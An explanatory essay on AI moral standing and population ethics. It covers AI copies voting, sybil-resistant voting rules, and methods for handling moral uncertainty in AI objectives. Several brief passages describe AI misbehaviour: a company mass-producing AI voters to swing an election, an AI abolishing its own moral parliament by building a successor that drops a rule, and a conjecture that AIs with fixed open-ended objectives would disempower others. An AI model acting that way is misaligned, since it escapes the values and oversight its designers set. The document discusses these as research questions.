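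As a compromise for a future with enormous wealth, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. By the total rule, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might also find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because 0.01 per cent of that wealth would far exceed what they have now. The proposal depends on that growth, because the residents would starve on 0.01 per cent of what the valley has today.

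The compromise also has to last. One option is to create digital minds that want to protect humans' share, but then their makers have designed their consent. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's wishes this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have no neutral default, since they must give a digital mind some preferences. This addresses the objection that designing preferences interferes with nature, but because programmers choose the mind's preferences, its agreement is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair.

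### When copies vote

Suppose 60 of 100 residents favour plan A and 40 favour plan B. A company that would profit from B trains an AI to prefer it and makes 21 copies. If each copy has a vote, B wins by 61 to 60, and the company has decided the election without changing any resident's mind. Baum notes that somebody could mass-produce AI voters by copying software onto new hardware. A single cyberattack could also change the values of every copy, and he suggests that this vulnerability might be a reason to deny such systems standing.

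Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in online elections, where one person can vote under several names. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting extra ballots. It satisfies participation if nobody does worse by voting than by not voting.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show how restrictive these two conditions are. Suppose a voter whose ranking has no ties adds a second ballot identical to their own. False-name-proofness implies that the new result is no better for them, and participation implies that it is no worse. Since they rank no two options equally, the result must stay the same. The rule can therefore respond to which opinions people hold but not to how many people hold them.

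Such a rule cannot distinguish a vote of 60 to 40 from a vote of 40 to 60. A rule that treats the options equally would have to pick opposite winners, so no rule without an element of chance can meet all three conditions.

Letting the voting rule use chance helps very little. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* describes all the rules that meet the conditions when extra ballots may also differ from the original. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one every voter prefers. If the voters disagree, it tosses a coin, so when there are only two options, a single dissenter among a million voters is enough to leave the result to chance.

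These results assume that extra ballots are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each one costs an amount c, where getting one's preferred result is worth 1. When both options have some support, the best rule gives the leading option this chance of winning:

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

If c is 0.01, a lead of 20 votes gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning. A lone supporter of B who adds 21 votes raises B's chance from 30 to 51 per cent. That gain is worth 0.21 to the supporter, but the extra votes also cost 0.21, so there is no net benefit. As the electorate grows, close results become rarer and the rule almost always picks the option that most people prefer.

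But B's 40 original supporters could split the cost and together gain 40 times as much as one supporter. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that resists such groups. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of favouring A, this rule picks the wrong winner at least 40 per cent of the time in very large electorates. A company with millions at stake in the dam is like such a group, since the result is worth far more to it than to any single resident.

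### Protecting the status quo

A different approach accepts that some voters may be fake or duplicated, called sybils, and limits the damage they can do. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) adds imaginary votes for the status quo. The aim is a voting rule that is safe, so that sybils cannot force a change on the genuine voters, and live, so that the genuine voters can still make changes.

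Suppose the status quo gets 21 extra votes to cancel the 21 copies. If A is the status quo, it wins 81 to 61. If B is the status quo, it wins 82 to 60, and the residents cannot get A, the plan that most of them want.

If everyone votes, safety requires as many imaginary votes as there are copies. If all 100 residents want a change, they must then outvote both the copies and the imaginary votes, which is possible only if there are fewer than 50 copies. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) likewise reports that genuine voters can keep the power to make changes as long as sybils make up less than about a third of the electorate. AI copies could exceed that limit within hours.

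If copies of an AI system could vote, low turnout would make it easier for them to outvote people. Meir and colleagues mention a budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part, so about 4,800 copies could have cast as many votes as all the human participants.

### Comparing the remedies

This research treats extra voters as fraudulent. But if AI copies are moral patients, each may be a real individual with a claim to be heard, so a remedy that stops the company may wrong the copies. The table shows how five remedies would affect the vote on A and B.

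| Remedy | Votes for A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 to 61 | B |
| The copies share one vote | 60 to 41 | A |
| New copies have to wait before voting | 60 to 40, later 60 to 61 | A, later B |
| Humans and AIs vote in separate chambers | 60 to 40 and 0 to 21 | No agreement |
| Votes count less if voters are not independent | 60 to 41.9 | A |
| The law allows at most ten copies | 60 to 50 | A |

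Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. They argue that people would want such a law for humans if humans could copy themselves. A company could get around the rule by training 21 slightly different AIs and denying that they are copies. A thief could also steal a system, make 1,000 copies with the opposite view and take over nearly all of its vote. The rule also becomes less fair to the copies as they live separate lives, just as it would be unfair to make identical twins share a vote at 40 because they started out almost the same.

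A waiting period before copies can vote gives them time to become different from one another, much as children have to wait until they are adults to vote. But the company can make its copies years before the election and give them all the same experiences so that they never diverge. The rule could also prevent most digital minds from ever voting. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace old minds with newer versions very quickly, so few might last long enough to vote. For a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, a one-year wait would feel like 1,000 years.

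If humans and AIs vote in separate chambers, AIs cannot outvote humans, however many AIs there are. But if both chambers have to agree, a company that fills the AI chamber with copies gains a veto. In the valley, a veto keeps the coal plant running. Separate chambers also don't settle how to count copies within the AI chamber, where one company's systems could outvote everybody else's. If 10,000 humans and ten million AIs had one chamber each, an AI's vote would have a thousandth of the influence of a human's. South Africa's 1984 parliament had separate chambers for white, Coloured and Indian voters, in a system that kept the white minority in control and gave black South Africans no chamber.

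Weighting by independence applies the remedy for near-duplicate outputs to voters. If n voters have views with a correlation of ρ, a standard statistical formula counts them as:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent voters

The formula discounts votes that are correlated, so the 21 copies count as 1.9 voters if their correlation is 0.5. The company could make its copies look independent by training them to disagree about everything except the dam. Applying the formula only to AIs would be discriminatory, since members of families and churches also share views, but applying it to everyone would punish people for agreeing. For example, a persecuted minority whose members all oppose their persecution could get little more than one vote.

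Finally, a government could limit how many minds anyone may create, by issuing permits or by requiring creators to set aside money for the minds' needs. Permits favour whoever gets them first, and a rich company could easily afford the deposit. Developers could also move to a country without limits. Denying a vote to an illegally created mind punishes it for what its creator did, but granting one gives the creator the vote that the law was meant to prevent. Limits also restrict the freedom to reproduce, though Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept similar limits if humans could have a baby every few minutes.

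All five remedies concern political power, and a designer can adopt any of them without discounting the copies' welfare. For example, a designer who makes 1,000 copies share one vote can still count pain in all of them as worse than pain in one.

### Denying standing

Some people reject standing for AI altogether. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI scientists on 30 October, said that machines are instruments, not persons. Quoting his own encyclical, he said AI systems have no body or experience and do not feel joy or pain. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing a faceless entity.

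If Leo is right that these systems have no experiences, their probability of consciousness is zero, and so is their expected weight, however many copies there are. Few scientific theories of consciousness justify that much certainty, but his warning about responsibility does not depend on it. In the election, the 21 AI votes express the company's wishes, and giving the copies rights would make the company's influence look like the will of independent citizens. This is a strong argument against giving AI systems votes or legal personality, but a weaker one against counting their welfare, since people can protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons.

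Shiller and colleagues warn that counting beings that have no welfare could also harm humans and other animals who do matter. If the AI gave a billion unconscious instances the weight of a million people, the valley's residents could lose their homes without anyone benefiting.

Baum describes the opposing argument by the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who would give legal standing to AIs that can interact in complex ways, are conscious of themselves and can pursue the good of a group. Hubbard argues that denying standing to beings that deserve it as much as humans do would undermine the equality on which democracies rest. Baum adds that excluding AIs simply because they would outvote humans resembles apartheid, in which a white minority disenfranchised a black majority. The comparison is persuasive if the AIs formed their own views, but much less so if one company made them all and chose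 what they want.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the dilemma by not building AIs that merit standing. Baum quotes him as writing that machines "should be inferior by design" and have no rights. If developers could do this reliably, there would be no AI voters to count or digital minds to mistreat. Baum objects that the systems with a claim to standing may also be the most capable, so people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

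Developers would also need to know which designs merit standing, and the estimates for current language models range from 0.5 to 79.3 per cent. Yampolskiy's policy therefore needs a threshold too. A developer who tolerates a 1 per cent chance could build today's systems under the lowest estimate but not under the others. Shiller and colleagues hope their model can help engineers design systems that are less likely to be conscious. Leaving happy digital minds uncreated is a loss under the total rule but not under the narrow person-affecting view.

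## When the rule itself is in doubt

A designer may find good arguments for several population rules and be unable to choose between them. Such doubt is reasonable because Arrhenius's theorem shows that every rule breaks at least one condition most people find plausible. Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer has to be uncertain. The AI must still act, so the designer needs a way to choose an option without knowing which rule is right.

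### Weighing the rules by their probability

Greaves and Ord examine a method that treats doubt about the rule like doubt about facts. For each option, the AI multiplies the value each rule gives it by the designer's credence in that rule (how likely the designer thinks the rule is to be correct), then adds up the results.

In the ten-person example, option Y raises the ten from 1 to 2, while option X only adds new people at 1.5. Suppose the designer has a credence of 1 per cent in the total rule and 99 per cent in the average rule. The designer multiplies every average by ten, so that both rules give the same value to a gain for one of the ten when nobody is added. The value of an option is then:

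V = 0.01 × total welfare + 0.99 × 10 × average welfare

Y scores 20. With 100 new people, X has a total of 160 and an average of 1.45, so it scores 16. The average under X always stays below 1.5, so the second part of its score stays below 14.85, but the first part grows by 0.015 with each new person, without limit. X overtakes Y at 346 new people and scores about 165 with 10,000, even though the designer is 99 per cent sure that Y is better.

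Greaves and Ord say that the total rule "overpowers" its rivals in such cases. They show that if the numbers are large enough, any credence above zero in the total rule makes it prevail over the average rule, variable-value rules and two person-affecting views. This happens because, under those rivals, a larger population can count as worse only up to some limit.

In realistic examples, the total rule can determine the choice even if the designer has surprisingly little credence in it. Suppose people now could give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years with seven billion people per century, the sacrifice's net gain under the total rule is 99 times its net loss under a person-affecting view. Making the sacrifice then has higher expected value than not making it if the designer's credence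 in the total rule is more than about 1 per cent of their credence in the person-affecting view. For a project to settle 100,000 planets, that threshold falls to about one in 100 million.

Critical-level rules are an exception, because the penalties they assign also grow without limit. A designer who divides their credence among several such rules ends up with a single critical-level rule, whose threshold is the average of the rules' thresholds, weighted by credence. If the only candidates are the total rule and a critical level of 1.6, X can win only if the designer's credence in the total rule is above 6.25 per cent. Below that, the combined threshold is higher than 1.5 and every new person counts against X.

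### The lack of a common scale

The figure of 346 depends on multiplying averages by ten. Without that step, X would overtake Y at 46 new people. Some philosophers conclude that expected value across moral theories is meaningless, because nothing in either rule determines how its units compare with the other's.

Greaves and Ord describe several replies. One is to find choices on which two theories agree and match their units there, as the factor of ten does for a fixed group of ten. Another is to put each theory's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, as relative utilitarianism does for people. If the options are X, Y and doing nothing, choosing X then requires a credence in the total rule of about 37 per cent when X adds 100 people, and of more than a third however many it adds. This makes it much harder for one theory to dominate, but the scale again depends on which options are available.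 A further reply is that moral theories already have comparable units, so there are many versions of the average rule, each with different stakes. The designer must then divide their credence among these versions, with no rule for how to do so.

Even a natural scale can be applied in two ways. Suppose everyone in a population is at 2 and the AI could add one person at 1.5. If the designer always multiplies averages by ten, the loss under the average rule shrinks as the population grows, and a 1 per cent credence in the total rule is enough to make the addition the better option in any population of 330 or more. If the designer multiplies averages by the size of the existing population, the loss never falls below 0.25, and with the same credence the addition is the worse option at every population size. Greaves and Ord's proof for this case assumes a scale that does not change with the population.

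### Domination by extreme views

Critics also object that under this method a view can decide the outcome even when the designer thinks it is almost certainly false. In the ten-person example, 1 per cent credence in the total rule is enough for the method to leave the ten at 1 and create about 18,900 people at 0.1 instead. Greaves and Ord concede that the method leads even someone with very little credence in any critical-level rule to a version of the repugnant conclusion, in which the lives are barely above the combined critical level.

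Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you an enormous reward. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile in expectation. Most people would keep the wallet, which suggests that expected value fails when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous. But the same people sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Greaves and Ord think that realistic choices about extinction are more like insurance, because the total rule has enough serious supporters to deserve a credence of at least about 1 per cent. They accept that someone could reasonably reject the method because of their results.

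The comparison with insurance is convincing for a few hundred people but less so for an AI that could create digital minds. If X could add 3.4 million of them at 1.5 each, a credence of one in a million in the total rule would be enough to favor X.

### A parliament of rules

The simplest alternative is to follow whichever rule has the highest credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result depends on how one counts theories. Someone might be 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but divide that credence equally among ten versions. Each version then has 9 per cent, so the person would follow a rival theory with 10 per cent, even if the act it recommends is wrong under all ten versions.

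"The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty" develops Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the AI's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. While they bargain, they believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority something. In fact, the AI takes the option with the most votes. Unlike real politicians, the imaginary delegates can be assumed not to notice this deception.

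In the ten-person example, one delegate represents the total rule and 99 represent the average rule. If the only options are X with 100 new people and Y, Y wins by 99 votes to one. A third option, a compromise, would raise the ten to 2 and create one child at 1.95. The delegate for the total rule expects a total of 21.4 from the vote between X and Y, and would get 21.95 from the compromise. The other delegates expect an average of 1.9945 and would get 1.9955, so all 100 have a reason to vote for the compromise. If X added a million people instead of 100, the lone delegate would refuse the compromise and hold out for X, but Y would still win because high stakes do not give a theory more delegates.

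The parliament has the faults of real voting. Majority preferences can form cycles, and a series of separate votes can produce an outcome that every theory ranks below the outcome of another available series. Bargaining over all future decisions at once would solve this, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to. Newberry and Ord doubt that such problems can be avoided. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty is too reckless with small chances of large gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent between choices.

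An AI might also abolish its own parliament. A participant in two workshops, commenting on the forum post *Polymath-style attack on the parliamentary model for moral uncertainty*, reported that they could not find a way to keep such a system stable when it builds a more powerful successor. For example, the 99 delegates could vote for a successor in which the total rule has no delegate. Dale and Saad nevertheless favour a parliamentary approach to AI alignment in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

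Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from bargaining theory. For each option or lottery, the AI works out how much better it is than some fallback according to each rule. It then chooses the one with the highest value of:

(gain under the total rule)^0.01 × (gain under the average rule)^0.99

Changing a rule's units makes no difference here, because it multiplies every option's score under that rule by the same number. If the fallback for each rule is whichever of X and Y that rule ranks lower, the AI has a 1 per cent chance of choosing X and a 99 per cent chance of choosing Y, however many people X would add. If the fallback is doing nothing, the AI always chooses Y until X would add 346 people. The chance that it chooses X then rises with the number of people but never reaches 2 per cent.

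When people bargain, the fallback is what would happen if the talks failed. Moral theories do not actually bargain, so the designer has to choose a fallback, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no clearly correct one. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected value is better than their own bargaining approach.

A designer who can divide resources may not need a lottery. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money between charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. This works for money, but the valley's government must either build the whole dam or not build it.

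### Objectives with built-in uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. He treats impossibility theorems as evidence about how uncertain the AI's objective should be. The conditions in Arrhenius's proof, for example, rank five populations in a cycle.

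Leaving some pairs unranked can break the cycle. Omitting just one of the five comparisons is not enough, because the other four together still imply a ranking for that pair. The AI must therefore be unsure about at least two.

The AI could instead assign each comparison a probability of being right. Any consistent ranking has to reverse at least one of the five comparisons, so their chances of being wrong add up to at least 100 per cent. At least one comparison must therefore have a 20 per cent or greater chance of being wrong. For a cycle of n comparisons, that threshold is 1/n.

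Eckersley suggests that such an AI choose the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Suppose the margin is 20 points. With 99 per cent credence in the average rule, the AI would choose Y. With 55 per cent credence in the average rule and 45 per cent in the total rule, it would ask. But it could ask only the ten people who already exist, who would gain from Y, and not the 100 who would live only under X.

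Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems with uncertain objectives will usually leave other agents free to act, while those with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower them. He offers no proof, but if he is right, uncertainty has a benefit beyond population ethics. Uncertainty about population rules alone might not have this effect, since an AI could be unsure how to value future people but still certain that it needs more resources.

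### Agreement and reversibility

An AI could choose to act only where the rules agree. Greaves and Ord point out that the rules sometimes agree more than they first seem to. For example, the average rule may support humanity's survival because later generations have tended to live better than earlier ones, so more of them would raise the all-time average. In the ten-person example, the total, average and critical-level rules and the narrow person-affecting view all rank Y above doing nothing. This eliminates doing nothing but does not settle the choice between X and Y.

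A designer could go further and choose Y because it is the only option that every rule ranks above doing nothing. But this gives each rule a veto, however low its credence, and favours the default, which in the valley is coal.

Another cautious policy is to prefer choices that the AI can reverse. If the AI chooses Y, it can still add 100 people at 1.5 later, for a total of 170, compared with 160 under X. Nobody can undo X in the same way, because the people it creates will already have lives of their own. The policy therefore favours Y, provided that Y leaves the AI with what it needs to create people later. Under the total rule, it does not matter that these would be different individuals, but it does matter to someone who thinks that the original 100 had a claim to exist.

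Waiting also has a downside. Greaves and Ord note that inaction is a kind of action, and every year the AI waits for better moral arguments leaves the ten at 1. A choice can also be reversible in some ways but not others. The government can dismantle turbines and replace a coal plant, but it cannot restore flooded farmland or repair lungs that the plant has damaged. An AI that aims to preserve people's options must still decide which losses matter most, and whose.

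The table shows what each method does with 1 per cent credence in the total rule and 99 per cent in the average rule.

| Method | X adds 100 people | X adds 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest rule | Y | Y |
| Expected value, averages multiplied by ten | Y | X |
| Expected value, each rule scored from 0 to 1 | Y | Y |
| Parliament with no compromise available | Y | Y |
| Bargaining, worse option as fallback | 99% Y, 1% X | 99% Y, 1% X |
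| Bargaining, doing nothing as fallback | Y | 98.1% Y, 1.9% X |
| Likeliest option, if it leads by a margin | Y | Y |
| Act only where the rules agree | Undecided | Undecided |
| Prefer reversible choices | Y, if X can follow later | Y, if X can follow later |

Most methods that resist domination do so by giving little or no weight to the number of lives at stake. A parliament with no compromise available would choose Y even with 49 per cent credence in the total rule and a billion happy lives under X. Someone who finds that choice too timid will want a method closer to expected value.

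### Combining theories and combining people

A moral parliament addresses a different problem from the parliament of citizens it resembles. Baum and Slavkovik separate moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a choice, from social aggregation, which combines the judgments of different people. They also describe uncertainty aggregation, which averages an option's value over possible circumstances and moral theories, as Greaves and Ord do for population rules.

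A person who loses every vote may have a complaint, but outvoting a moral theory such as the total rule wrongs nobody unless the theory is right. Giving each theory a proportional share of influence therefore needs a justification other than fairness to the theories.

Designers can confuse the two tasks by taking their credences from opinion polls. If 99 per cent of the valley's residents prefer the average rule, a designer might give it a credence of 99 per cent. But the poll leaves out everyone who would exist only if the dam is built, so the designer would be mistaking a decision about who has standing for evidence about ethics. Eckersley raises a similar worry about AI systems that learn their objectives from human guidance. Pooling the preferences of existing people may already build something like a person-affecting view into those objectives.

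Pooling judgments from different settings can also reverse a preference that holds in every setting. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations can violate the weak Pareto principle, and likens the result to Simpson's paradox. Suppose that in one study 9 of 10 people approve of the turbines and 80 of 100 approve of coal, while in another 30 of 100 approve of the turbines and 2 of 10 approve of coal. The turbines have more support in both studies, by 90 to 80 per cent and by 30 to 20 per cent, but pooling the answers gives coal about 75 per cent and the turbines about 35 per cent.

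### Doing without a combined objective

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give different AI systems different norms, suited to their social roles and agreed by "all relevant stakeholders". An AI that advises the valley's government might have to report each plan's effects honestly, including effects on people downstream and on future residents. It can do this without adding together different people's welfare, so the proposal avoids part of the problem for the adviser. The government still has to choose a plan. Somebody also has to decide who the relevant stakeholders are when the norms are written, and future residents have a stake in those norms but cannot take part in negotiating them.

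*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a democratic approach in which people agree on principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, instead of a system continuously aggregating their views. Their active endorsement could make the principles legitimate as well as justified. In 2025, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling described alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Baum and Slavkovik classify this approach as deriving principles from fair deliberation, but still consider it social aggregation because it needs rules about who takes part and how their views count.

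Thinking in terms of claims changes the question about possible people. A child who will certainly be born can have a claim against the poisoning of a river, even if the child cannot yet voice it, but it is much harder to say that a child who is never born has a claim to have been created. An approach based on claims therefore leans towards a person-affecting view and would probably favour Y. Supporters of the total rule reject that answer to the question of who counts.

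In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a preference ranking records what people choose but not why. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which represent people's reasons and distinguish lasting values from habits, addictions and social pressure. Such a model could record that the woman with weak lungs favours the turbines because later generations may need the farmland. Those generations would then count in the decision, but only because she happens to care about them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

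Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences because even coherent and widely shared values can lead societies into dysfunction. They would make competence the AI's objective and treat factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints it may not trade away. Within those limits, people could still choose between competing values. They also doubt that negotiation among stakeholders is safe, because parties who find, for example, bribery acceptable might write it into the agreement.

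Their standards would stop an AI from inventing rainfall figures to promote the dam, regardless of who has moral standing. But all three plans could be lawful, and an AI could describe each accurately and carry it out competently. Kazeev and Phan leave contested goals to legitimate disagreement, so the choice between X and Y remains open. Requiring lawfulness also means accepting the law's view of who counts, and the law currently gives little protection to AI systems and possible people.

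*Justice After Identity* calls alignment a matter of "justified governance" and considers whether language models could help judge what is just. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's standpoints, whereas a model trained on the writing of many people might approach impartiality by combining their standpoints into a "view from everywhere". The paper warns that such a model may only average its sources or repeat the cautious language that its training rewarded. The model's training data also determine which standpoints it can combine. People have written a great deal about future generations, animals and digital minds, but the data include nothing written by the valley's future residents.
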